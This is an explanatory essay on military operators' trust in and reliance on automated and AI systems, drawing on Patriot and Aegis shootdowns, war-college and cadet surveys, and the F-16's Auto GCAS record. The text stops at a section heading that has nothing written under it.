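# Operators' trust in autonomous military systems compared with how those systems perform

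## Trust, reliance and the systems in question

Operators of automated military systems have to decide, sometimes within seconds, how far to believe what a system reports, and they can trust it too much or too little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army crew operating Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, fired on what the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The target was a British Tornado jet, as the Army psychologist John Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes reported that a nearby aircraft was descending, while Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed it climbing. The crew shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner, and nearly 300 people died, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024).

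The vocabulary for such errors comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished use, in which an operator chooses to switch automation on or off, from misuse, which is relying on it too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it. Their fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers who automate a task without regard for how this affects the people working with the machine. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give civilian examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

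Trust is an operator's belief that a system will perform as expected when something is at stake. Reliance is whether the operator then follows the system, checks it or overrides it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also ask how finely an operator's trust distinguishes between parts of a system. An operator may have good reason to trust a radar's measurement of speed and much less to trust the label software gives the object, so a single level of trust in the whole system will be wrong for one of them.

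A system's reliability varies with circumstances, including how rare the threat is. Suppose that a classifier labels nine aircraft in ten correctly, whether they are hostile or harmless, and that ten of the thousand aircraft in an area are hostile. The classifier will flag nine of the hostile aircraft and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only one warning in twelve will be right. An operator who hears "90 per cent accurate" and expects nine warnings in ten to be right has ignored the base rate, which is the share of all aircraft that are hostile, here one in a hundred. Parasuraman and Riley blamed false alarms for much of the disuse they reviewed, and traced many of those alarms to designers who had set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the danger was.

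Systems can also be brittle, meaning that they work well in ordinary situations but tend to fail in unusual or ambiguous ones. Operators of a brittle system therefore learn very little from months of good performance about how it will handle those situations, and Hawley observes that long periods of success tend to make crews complacent.

Automation bias is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. It produces commission errors, in which an operator acts on wrong output, and omission errors, in which the operator fails to act because the system gave no alert. A review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports these errors in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting a system's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026),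 in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that an operator without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may simply be using the system well.

The labels "bias" and "aversion" are both easy to apply too freely. An operator who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100, and who has no better information, will eventually follow it when it is wrong. One such commission error is not enough to show bias, because habitually overriding the system would have caused more mistakes. An operator who never takes in a correct reading has not rejected it, even if the result looks like aversion to an observer.

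### Why trust and reliance have to be kept apart

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", so asking operators how much they trust a system often fails to predict what they will do. In their account, information about a system shapes an operator's beliefs, those beliefs shape trust, and trust leads to an intention to rely on the system. The operator acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all interfere with this process. For example, an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

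The opposite mismatch, heavy reliance with modest trust, appeared in an experiment that Linda Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Students performed simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that told them when to respond. The aid was right 94 per cent of the time, but the students estimated about 82 per cent, so by that measure they trusted it too little. Yet when its instructions contradicted their instruments, which they knew were always accurate, they followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six.

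Students show much the same pattern with today's AI systems. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which draws on interviews and think-aloud sessions, reports that students complained of invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied heavily on the AI. They showed the opposite pattern with human experts.

There is less evidence from serving personnel. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated tasks at once, with automation they could switch on for each. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their stated trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They also used it about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The busier they felt, the more often they accepted a prompt to hand a task over to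 the automation. The sample was too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use.

The result does fit the wider literature, though. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found the average correlation between them across people "quite low". They also found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found something closer to the reverse. Their 80 online participants judged whether a pattern was mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid whose reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of them and fell from 100 to 50 for the rest. Stated trust stayed flat, while participants' willingness to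 switch to the aid's answer weakly followed its reliability.

Trust and reliance can also change together. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car. When the car swerved slightly in heavy rain, the drivers reported less trust, watched the road more and took over more often. This need not contradict the low correlation in Patton and Wickens, who compared different people, whereas the simulator study compared the same people under easy and hard conditions. If that explains the difference, a questionnaire is a poor way to identify operators who will rely too much, but a change in one operator's answers may still indicate a change in their reliance.

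### How an air-defence unit decides to fire

An engagement begins when a radar detects an object and starts to follow it. The running record of the object's position, speed and course is called a track. The crew work from tracks on a screen and usually never see the aircraft.

A person or a machine must then establish what the object is and whose it is. Classification sorts it by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. Identification labels it friend, hostile or unknown. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that for both Patriot and Aegis, the evidence for identity includes the track's location and speed, any electronic emissions, and the reply to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. No reply could mean an enemy or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. A Navy training manual from 1991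 warned crews that the IFF equipment might be at fault and advised them to direct as many friendly aircraft as possible to the unknown contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, crews were to assume the contact was an enemy.

The rules of engagement then state when a unit may fire. Commanders supplement them with weapon control orders, which loosen or tighten that permission, criteria for self-defence, and orders that govern who may fly where. Much of this exists to prevent fratricide, the military term for a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. However, the rules depend on the labels already assigned. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had permission to fire in self-defence because the system had labelled the jet an anti-radar missile. A classification error can therefore lead to a lawful order to shoot even when the rules are sound.

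The last step before launch is authorisation, which depends on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot picks out and ranks threatening targets but fires only if a human authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a human stops it. Aegis has two corresponding settings. An operator who hesitates or is looking at another screen therefore prevents the shot in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode. After launch, a Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight.

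"Semi-automatic" describes only who authorises the shot. Identification is set separately, so a crew can leave it to the software while keeping the decision to fire. A human then gives the order based on a label the software assigned.

### Controlling, supervising and taking advice

In military terms, an operator is "in the loop" when the system does nothing until he or she acts, and "on the loop" when the system runs by itself and the operator supervises, stepping in when it goes wrong. Hawley, who spent more than 35 years around Patriot, thinks people are very bad at supervising, even though it looks like the lighter job. An Army general described the difficulty to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The supervisor has to stay alert while nothing happens, notice the rare failure, work out what is going on and take over in time, using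 skills that have had little recent practice.

The position of the switch does not determine which of these jobs a crew is doing. Hawley argues that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. An operator who approves every target the software proposes has formal control but adds no judgement. Hawley does not conclude that crews should always control the system closely. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, operators who distrust the automation and insist on a say in each shot may be too slow to stop the attack.

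An AI advisor, or decision-support system, recommends a judgement or an action, which a human may accept or reject. One example is the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps American forces to identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days this once took. An advisor can't launch a weapon, so at least one person must decide to act before its mistake leads to an attack, whereas a Patriot in automatic mode fires unless someone intervenes. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode is more like an advisor, because it also proposes an action and waits for a person to decide. One difference is that current AI systems, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin observe, often fail by producing something false but plausible, which makes the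 error hard for the person checking it to notice.

### Evidence of belief and evidence of performance

Researchers learn what operators believe about a system mostly from surveys and interviews. Ranes and colleagues, for instance, gave aviators six statements about trusting automation before the experiment and, after each trial, twelve about the automation they had just used. Such answers record a general impression, whereas reliance has to be observed case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) applies this distinction to AI advice. To measure reliance, researchers log how long the automation stays on or how often an operator overrides it. Holland and colleagues counted how often people who had first disagreed with the aid changed their answer to match it.

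Experimenters know how well a system performs in a laboratory because they set its performance themselves. In the field, researchers have to rely on official inquiries, tests and operational records, all of which have gaps. Inquiries follow disasters, so they provide little information about the uneventful days when the same crew rightly relied on the same system. Investigators also judge decisions knowing the outcome. Hawley accuses an Army board of hindsight bias for deciding that an officer had had enough evidence to stop a missile already in flight. Tests follow scripts, and Hawley reports that Patriot crews still make errors like those of 2003 when a test departs from its script. Combat records cover few engagements, and armed forces keep many of the records secret.

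The field evidence also tends to show more about what crews did than about what they believed. After a shootdown, investigators can usually establish the crew's actions, but they have to reconstruct its beliefs from later interviews, training and doctrine. The fact that a crew followed the system does not prove that they trusted it. Skitka's students followed their system against instruments they knew to be accurate, even though they had rated it as less reliable than it was.

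## What soldiers and officers say in surveys

In most surveys of military trust in AI, respondents answer questions about systems they have never used. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, ran the most detailed one in October 2023, an experiment among officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The US military picks its generals and admirals from this group, so their opinions are likely to affect which systems it adopts.

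### A conjoint experiment at two war colleges

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment to find out which features of an AI system raise or lower officers' trust in it. In this kind of survey, the researcher writes a description with several blanks, fills each blank at random from a short list, and asks the respondent to rate the result. Each respondent rates several of these descriptions. Because chance decides which features appear together, descriptions of high-precision systems resemble those of low-precision systems, on average, in every other respect. If people rate them differently, and the gap is too large to be luck, precision must be the reason.

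In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers to imagine the Army using a new AI-based technology in a large war with an enemy of similar strength. Each officer read nine descriptions of how the technology was used and with what results, and rated their trust for each one from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither trust nor distrust.

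The main measure is the marginal mean, the average rating of all descriptions that contained a given feature, whatever else they contained. The table gives these averages for the nine features Lushenko varied. Figures marked "about" come from combining a reported average with a reported difference.

| Feature | Versions the officers read | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | ground, air, space | no clear difference |
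| Purpose | strikes, intelligence collection, protection, relaying communications | 0.68 for intelligence, 0.66 for protection, about 0.61 for strikes |
| Precision | moderate, substantial, maximum | 0.59, 0.62, 0.70 |
| Autonomy | manual, shared between human and machine, full | 0.68 for shared, 0.59 for full, manual in between |
| Civilian casualties | from 0–2 upwards | about 0.78 at the lowest toll, 0.47 at the highest |
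| Friendly soldiers saved | from 0–2 upwards | 0.58 at the lowest number |
| Contribution to the mission | low, medium, high | 0.67 for high, about 0.62 for medium |
| Regulation | none, American, international | about 0.58, 0.66, 0.67 |
| Other countries using it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel, Saudi Arabia | no clear difference |

The officers' ratings for moderate and maximum precision differ by 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. Their ratings for moderate and substantial precision were nearly the same, and only the rating for maximum precision clearly differed. They were especially wary of fully autonomous strikes. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

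Every average in the table is above the midpoint except the one for the highest civilian death toll, so the typical officer was mildly trusting and became more or less so as the details changed. These averages suggest that the officers were less sceptical of working with AI than Lushenko describes.

The ratings also probably don't measure trust in the sense of a belief that the system will perform as expected. International regulation raised them by 0.09 compared with no regulation, nearly as much as increasing precision from moderate to maximum, although a treaty does not make a classifier more accurate. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, but a system that kills many civilians may be working as its designers expected. The officers seem to have rated whether they would approve of using the system, and reliability was one of several considerations. Some may have taken regulation as a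 sign that somebody had tested the technology, but the experiment can't distinguish that from approval.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, the kind leaders make in a crisis. However, the officers read about a technology that Army forces were using in a war, and the Modern War Institute article treats the same survey as one about partnering with machines on the battlefield. Lushenko thinks the attitudes probably carry over between tactics and strategy, and suggests that anyone who disagrees repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does that, the results are better evidence of attitudes toward weapons and sensors than of attitudes toward AI advice to a head of state.

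### Supporting a system without trusting it

An officer may want the military to adopt a system and still not trust it. Lushenko found signs of this in a separate survey at the same two colleges in the same month (*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 29 November 2023). Lushenko randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about an AI system that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth group, the baseline, read a description without those details. All the officers rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

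Officers' trust in strategic decisions under machine oversight was 18.8 per cent below the baseline, and their support was 18.3 per cent below. When humans kept oversight of strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 per cent below the baseline. Lushenko calls battlefield decisions under machine oversight "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body. Officers' support for this was about 6.5 per cent above the baseline and significantly higher than their trust in it.

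Lushenko's explanation is that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare that the Army and Navy already assume in their planning. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a later podcast with the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, he said more bluntly that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust".

That may be right, but the ratings don't measure the officers' reasons. An officer can expect a system to make mistakes and still want it, because the existing method is slower or an enemy will have something similar. Officers who worried about falling behind other countries did report more trust in these systems. Lushenko also gives no sample size for this survey, so it is hard to judge how stable a difference of a few per cent is.

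If the gap is real, armed forces could misjudge how a new system has been received. Senior officers' enthusiasm for buying it would be poor evidence that they expect it to work, and the operators who later receive it may have had no say in the purchase.

### Cadets in the United States and Australia

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to nearly 500 American cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students to become officers. They gave more than 4,000 ratings. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the war-college officers did and were more willing to work with systems that would misidentify more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

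Lushenko does not attribute this to misplaced optimism, and accepting more errors from a more useful system can be reasonable, depending on the consequences of an error. A false alarm from a surveillance camera wastes a few minutes, but one from a weapon can kill a friendly pilot. An average over many imaginary systems does not show whether the cadets considered this difference.

Lushenko and Sparrow returned to cadets' views in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Describing their research in the podcast, Lushenko said that cadets could be trained to trust AI that directs troops in battle about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. Sparrow was wary of deferring to young people on the grounds that they grew up with computers, arguing that people who are used to a technology may have stopped noticing what is wrong with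 it. Henschke added that whether someone trusts a machine has to be kept separate from whether the machine deserves that trust.

In early 2019 Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. They asked how willing the cadets would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", and described four robots, each more independent than the last.

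Only 3.3 per cent of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a human operator controlled every function, rising to 6 per cent when the robot performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. Willingness fell sharply when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a set area, with only 51.7 per cent willing or somewhat willing. For the last robot, which would count as a fully autonomous lethal weapon, 13.2 per cent gave an unqualified yes.

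The share of cadets who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with such a weapon was 41.9 per cent in the Navy, 48.2 per cent in the Army and 50 per cent in the Air Force. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a significant majority would refuse, but their figures don't quite support this, because any majority has to include cadets who were unsure.

The Australian survey also shows that wording affects answers. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the milder descriptions fit equipment the cadets would probably accept, such as remotely operated gun turrets or the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles. A few dozen cadets still balked at these descriptions, apparently because of the word "robot" and the mention of combat. When asked which risks mattered to their decision, over 86 per cent rated accurate targeting and identification as important, compared with 75.5 per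 cent for losing human control and 59.4 per cent for accountability.

Lushenko says that senior officers in a third country, at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College, weigh much the same factors when they judge AI, and cites a 2025 study of them by Miron and colleagues. That study, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (published in *Neuroethics*), is mainly about the ethics of enhancing soldiers' abilities, so it is at best indirect evidence about British officers' trust in AI.

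### Ground controllers who preferred a pilot in the cockpit

Some surveys have reached people who already used the technology. Between 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American ground controllers and observers, the troops who direct air strikes from the ground, and asked whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations. When friendly troops were under fire, the controllers preferred the crewed aircraft. Pilots flew the drones remotely, so the survey concerns trust in a machine and its distant crew together, rather than trust in an autonomous system.

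Macdonald and Schneider published the full study in 2019. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), their earlier reply to critics, sets out part of the analysis. It distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Their "confidence" is close to what most human-factors researchers call trust, and their "trust" is close to an intention to rely on the drone. They could not establish how much confidence a controller needs before being willing to use a drone.

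In War on the Rocks, the critics Jon Askonas and Colby Howard suggested that limited experience with drones had given controllers a skewed picture of drone pilots, whom some imagined as coffee-drinking gamers with no feeling for the troops below. In Macdonald and Schneider's data, an average of only 20 per cent of the strikes and other missions a controller had directed involved drones. Controllers with above-average drone experience were slightly keener on drones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.308). Having directed an armed drone in combat made no significant difference either.

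Personal contact looked a little more promising. Controllers had met the crew face to face before 12 per cent of missions with crewed aircraft and 6 per cent of those with drones. Among controllers with more than average contact with drone pilots, the share who preferred drones and the share with no preference both doubled. This result also fell short of statistical significance, though not by much (p = 0.1146).

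Another reply in War on the Rocks cited commanders' requests during the battle to retake Raqqa from Islamic State. A unit commander described "endless demand" for close air support from drones, even though other aircraft were available. Actual requests are better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire. But the quotation came from an Air Force news release, and commanders can use drones heavily while trusting them only modestly, especially when the alternative is to wait.

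Controllers may also have had good reasons for their preference. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) describes the "soda straw" problem, in which a drone pilot sees sharp video of a small area and can miss what is happening around it. This is dangerous when friendly troops are close to the enemy. A controller who preferred a pilot with a wider view may have judged the drones of 2014 correctly. Macdonald and Schneider say they did not set out to test whether the controllers' perceptions were accurate.

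### Soldiers who had handled the equipment

Researchers at a US Army armaments laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey have tried to reach soldiers who work more closely with the machines. Between December 2023 and September 2024, they surveyed more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, after field exercises and online. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of four questionnaires. Eighty-eight people answered open questions about lethal autonomous weapons, and 140 rated how far they agreed with statements about battlefield robots. Another 22 stated what level of confidence an AI system's output would need before they acted on it, and ten answered similar questions under looser and tighter rules for opening fire.

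Some soldiers said they would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, while others would let AI identify, target and attack. Like the war-college officers, the soldiers were generally more comfortable with AI that finds and watches things than with AI that shoots. They also raised issues not covered in Lushenko's experiment, such as battery life, bad weather, network failures and weight. Many expected they would need to stay near the machine and watch it closely, which would reduce the labour it saved.

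The soldiers' standards of accuracy varied with the question. In the open answers, they wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some demanded 100 per cent for friendly forces and civilians. When soldiers had to say how confident the system must report being before they would act on its output, their answers averaged 70 to 80 per cent. If the system's confidence figures are accurate, output at 75 per cent confidence is wrong one time in four. The two sets of answers need not conflict, because the second questionnaire also covered steps short of firing, and different soldiers may have answered each. The questionnaires had 22 and ten respondents, and Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about the thresholds.

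It is unclear how many of these soldiers had used an autonomous weapon. Mezzacappa and colleagues criticise their own questions for inviting "abstract theoretical speculations" and recommend asking soldiers about particular functions of particular systems they have operated.

In another project from the same laboratory, *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gathered data from 114 soldiers at six events. Thirteen took part in a tabletop war game, and 26 used simulated weapons in a virtual environment. Ten watched drones drop munitions and helped to assemble and take apart the equipment. The other 65 took part in field exercises or live firing with real drones, four-legged robots or mission-planning software. At several events, the soldiers filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training and again after using the equipment. Researchers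 need repeated measurements like these to see whether trust changes with experience.

At the live-fire event, the researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups, whose drones worked with varying success. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. A weaponised four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six operators could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

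Mezzacappa and colleagues report no trust scores from any of the six events. They examined the questionnaire answers from three of the events using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in similar ways. It produced four groups, one of which made little sense because questions favourable to the machine counted negatively. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust, and attributed some of the problem to questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

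There is no good evidence yet on whether hands-on users trust these systems more or less than other personnel do. The ground controllers' answers weakly suggest that experience makes people slightly more favourable, but the differences could be due to chance. The soldiers' attention to batteries and breakdowns seems to come from experience, but it may only reflect the survey format. The soldiers could answer in their own words, while Lushenko's officers could rate only the features they were given, although they could comment afterwards.

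### How far the answers can be taken

The precision result from the war colleges is the closest these surveys come to testing calibration. Officers rightly trusted more precise systems more, but they knew the precision only because the description stated it. Nobody can give an operator in the field an equivalent figure for the situation at hand, because test results come from other conditions, where the base rate may differ. An officer who responds sensibly to the words "maximum precision" may be unable to tell a precise system from an imprecise one by working with it.

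The experiment by Ranes and colleagues with Army aviators suggested that people who rate a system higher do not necessarily rely on it more. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations and recorded their choices, partly because earlier work on AI and moral decisions had relied on surveys alone. Their findings cast doubt on the common assumption that people always give some weight to a decision-support system's advice. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

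The surveys also can't show whether anyone's trust is too high or too low. An average of 0.70 could be too much trust in one system and too little in another, depending on how well each performs. Most of the systems are imaginary, so they have no record of performance. The controllers knew real drones, but Macdonald and Schneider did not compare their preferences with how often each kind of aircraft hit the right target.

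The samples are also narrow. They are mainly American and lean heavily towards officers and cadets, while many of the people who operate air-defence consoles or fly small drones are enlisted. Lushenko surveyed whoever he could reach, as did Macdonald and Schneider, who studied ground controllers and relied on respondents to recruit others. Cadets are a particularly uncertain guide because their training is probably not typical of the military today, as Michael Horowitz, who helped to run an experiment with West Point cadets, cautioned in Defense One (2026). The most recent answers date from September 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since then.

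Finally, soldiers and officers may give the answers they think their superiors want to hear. Lushenko expects this to have a powerful effect in the military, where leaders shape attitudes to new technology. It could raise or lower the trust that respondents report, because senior leaders praise AI as decisive in future wars, while military policy and training stress human judgement and the protection of civilians.

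Lushenko replies that conjoint designs reduce the problem. Officers rate bundles of nine features, and the researcher infers their priorities from many ratings, so no officer has to state that, for example, civilian deaths matter less than winning. This is a fair defence of the comparisons between features. It is a weaker defence of the overall level of trust, because an officer who wants to seem open to AI can add a point to every rating without changing the differences between them. It doesn't apply to the finding that officers support systems they don't trust, because Lushenko asked about support and trust directly.

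## What pilots believe about cockpit automation, and its record

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a rare case in which researchers have studied pilots' trust in a military system and its owners have published some of its record. When the jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. It is meant to prevent crashes in which an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground. These account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. In such crashes the pilot has often blacked out under high g-forces, lost track of which way is up, or focused too long on a target.

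### How the system takes control

Auto GCAS uses the jet's position, a stored digital map of the terrain and data on the aircraft's performance. The software predicts the jet's path, scans the terrain around and ahead of it, and calculates how many seconds remain before even a hard pull-up would come too late. When that margin falls to 1.5 seconds, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the manoeuvre.

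Earlier designs measured the danger by height above the ground, which works badly for a fighter. A jet that flies at 900 km/h and pulls up at a steady 5 g without losing speed needs about 25 metres of height to level out from a 10-degree dive, but about 450 metres from a 45-degree dive. An alarm set at one fixed height will therefore sound too early in the shallow dive or too late in the steep one.

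The developers got the 1.5 seconds from flight tests with pilots. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers used the results to estimate how late an automatic recovery had to begin for pilots not to consider it a nuisance.

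The developers also ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then avoid impeding the mission, and only then avoid a collision. This order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off if it endangers them or gets in their way, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off.

### What pilots feared and what changed their minds

US Air Force slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2017), from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describe "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to the system. Pilots mainly feared interference, because a jet that pulls up by itself unnecessarily during a low attack ruins the attack. They had also used an older system that only gave warnings. An F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that the older system worked, usually late or at very low altitude, but had "its share of nuisance alarms" and false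 calls to pull up.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and found that the lack of false alarms did the most to build their trust in the system. The pilots also trusted it more because they had seen it work in tests and because it used the recovery maneuver they had learned in training. They could tell when it was about to act because two chevrons on the head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the pilot's eyes, move closer together as the danger grows.

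In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, a paper from the same project, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report that pilots said Auto GCAS did not step in sooner than they would have pulled up themselves. Most strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers behind it. Pilots said this had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it, so their trust began with the reputation of people they knew.

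These test pilots were an unusually favourable sample, because they had worked with Auto GCAS for a median of two and a half years and test pilots had helped to set the threshold they praised. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) later interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots who used the system in ordinary service. They concluded that pilots generally received it well and trusted it appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, were influenced by reports of lives saved, and tended to blame faults on hardware.

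Blaming the sensor could leave a pilot's trust in the software well or poorly calibrated. The sensor may be broken, but a pilot who always blames it will keep trusting the software even when the software is at fault.

Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots might trust the system too much. They thought a pilot who believes it will always step in might fly more aggressively and use the chevrons as a guide to how low it is safe to go. Later interviews with service pilots also suggested that the chevrons could change how they flew, although the design assumes that pilots will fly exactly as they did before they had the system.

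### Saves and nuisance activations

According to Air Combat Command, developers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 test flights by the autumn of 2010. Dividing three by the number of trials, a common rule of thumb for a run with no failures, gives a failure rate below 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The estimate holds in service only if conditions resemble those in the tests. It also does not measure how often the system would act when there was no danger.

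The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. An Air Force manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it saved two pilots within four months, one of them during a steep strafing attack. By July 2020, it had saved ten aircraft and 11 pilots, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The most recent total, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, as reported on 2 December by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's own page gives the same totals beside plans for 2019 and 2020, so they may be out of date.

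Another AFRL page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. Lyons and colleagues make clear that this figure was a design goal, and that the developers wanted a system that would have prevented up to 98 per cent of past crashes. Calculating a success rate in service would also require a count of equipped jets that hit the ground anyway. AFRL's Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s, which is encouraging but doesn't provide that count.

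The counts of saves have no matching count of nuisance activations, which were the pilots' chief concern. The one piece of indirect evidence is an online survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots, in which about 12 per cent, or some 17 people, said they had experienced an activation. That is more people in one sample than the 13 pilots the system is known to have saved anywhere, so most activations are probably not confirmed saves. Some of the others may have been sensible recoveries from situations the pilot would have survived anyway, and some may have been nuisances, but the survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

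It also means that seven in eight pilots had never experienced an activation and had to judge the system from videos, training and other pilots' stories.

### Whether trust lagged behind performance

A version of Auto GCAS was flying on a research F-16 in the mid-1980s, nearly 30 years before squadrons received it. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, attributes much of the delay to computers that could not yet store enough data for use on operational aircraft. The delay is therefore weak evidence that pilots distrusted the system. NLR also says that the prospect of saving money finally persuaded the Pentagon. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that every dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of aircraft.

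Officials were also reluctant, for reasons that had little to do with the system's reliability. Koltai and colleagues heard that combat equipment often took priority over safety equipment for funding, and that some decision-makers still believed good pilots don't crash. They quote the view that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Supporters of Auto GCAS responded by presenting it as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety.

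The pilots' resistance was more reasonable than the delay suggests. They knew from the older system that ground-collision warnings could be false, and a false recovery would be worse because it would take control of the jet away from them. Once the developers had dealt with this problem, the test pilots accepted the new system, and service pilots seem to have done so within about three years of its arrival. Trust may have lagged somewhat behind performance, since the 2010 tests had already gone well, but the evidence for a long period of unjustified distrust is weak. Nobody measured service pilots' trust before and after the design changed.

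Records of how often pilots switched Auto GCAS off would be better evidence of their trust than any interview, and government orders for the system are a poor substitute for those records. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force's chief of staff to speed up installation, as 自由時報 reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Israel is buying the system too, and the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026). Governments clearly think it works, but Lushenko's surveys suggested that officers can support a technology without trusting it.

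### Surprises and lost practice among airline pilots

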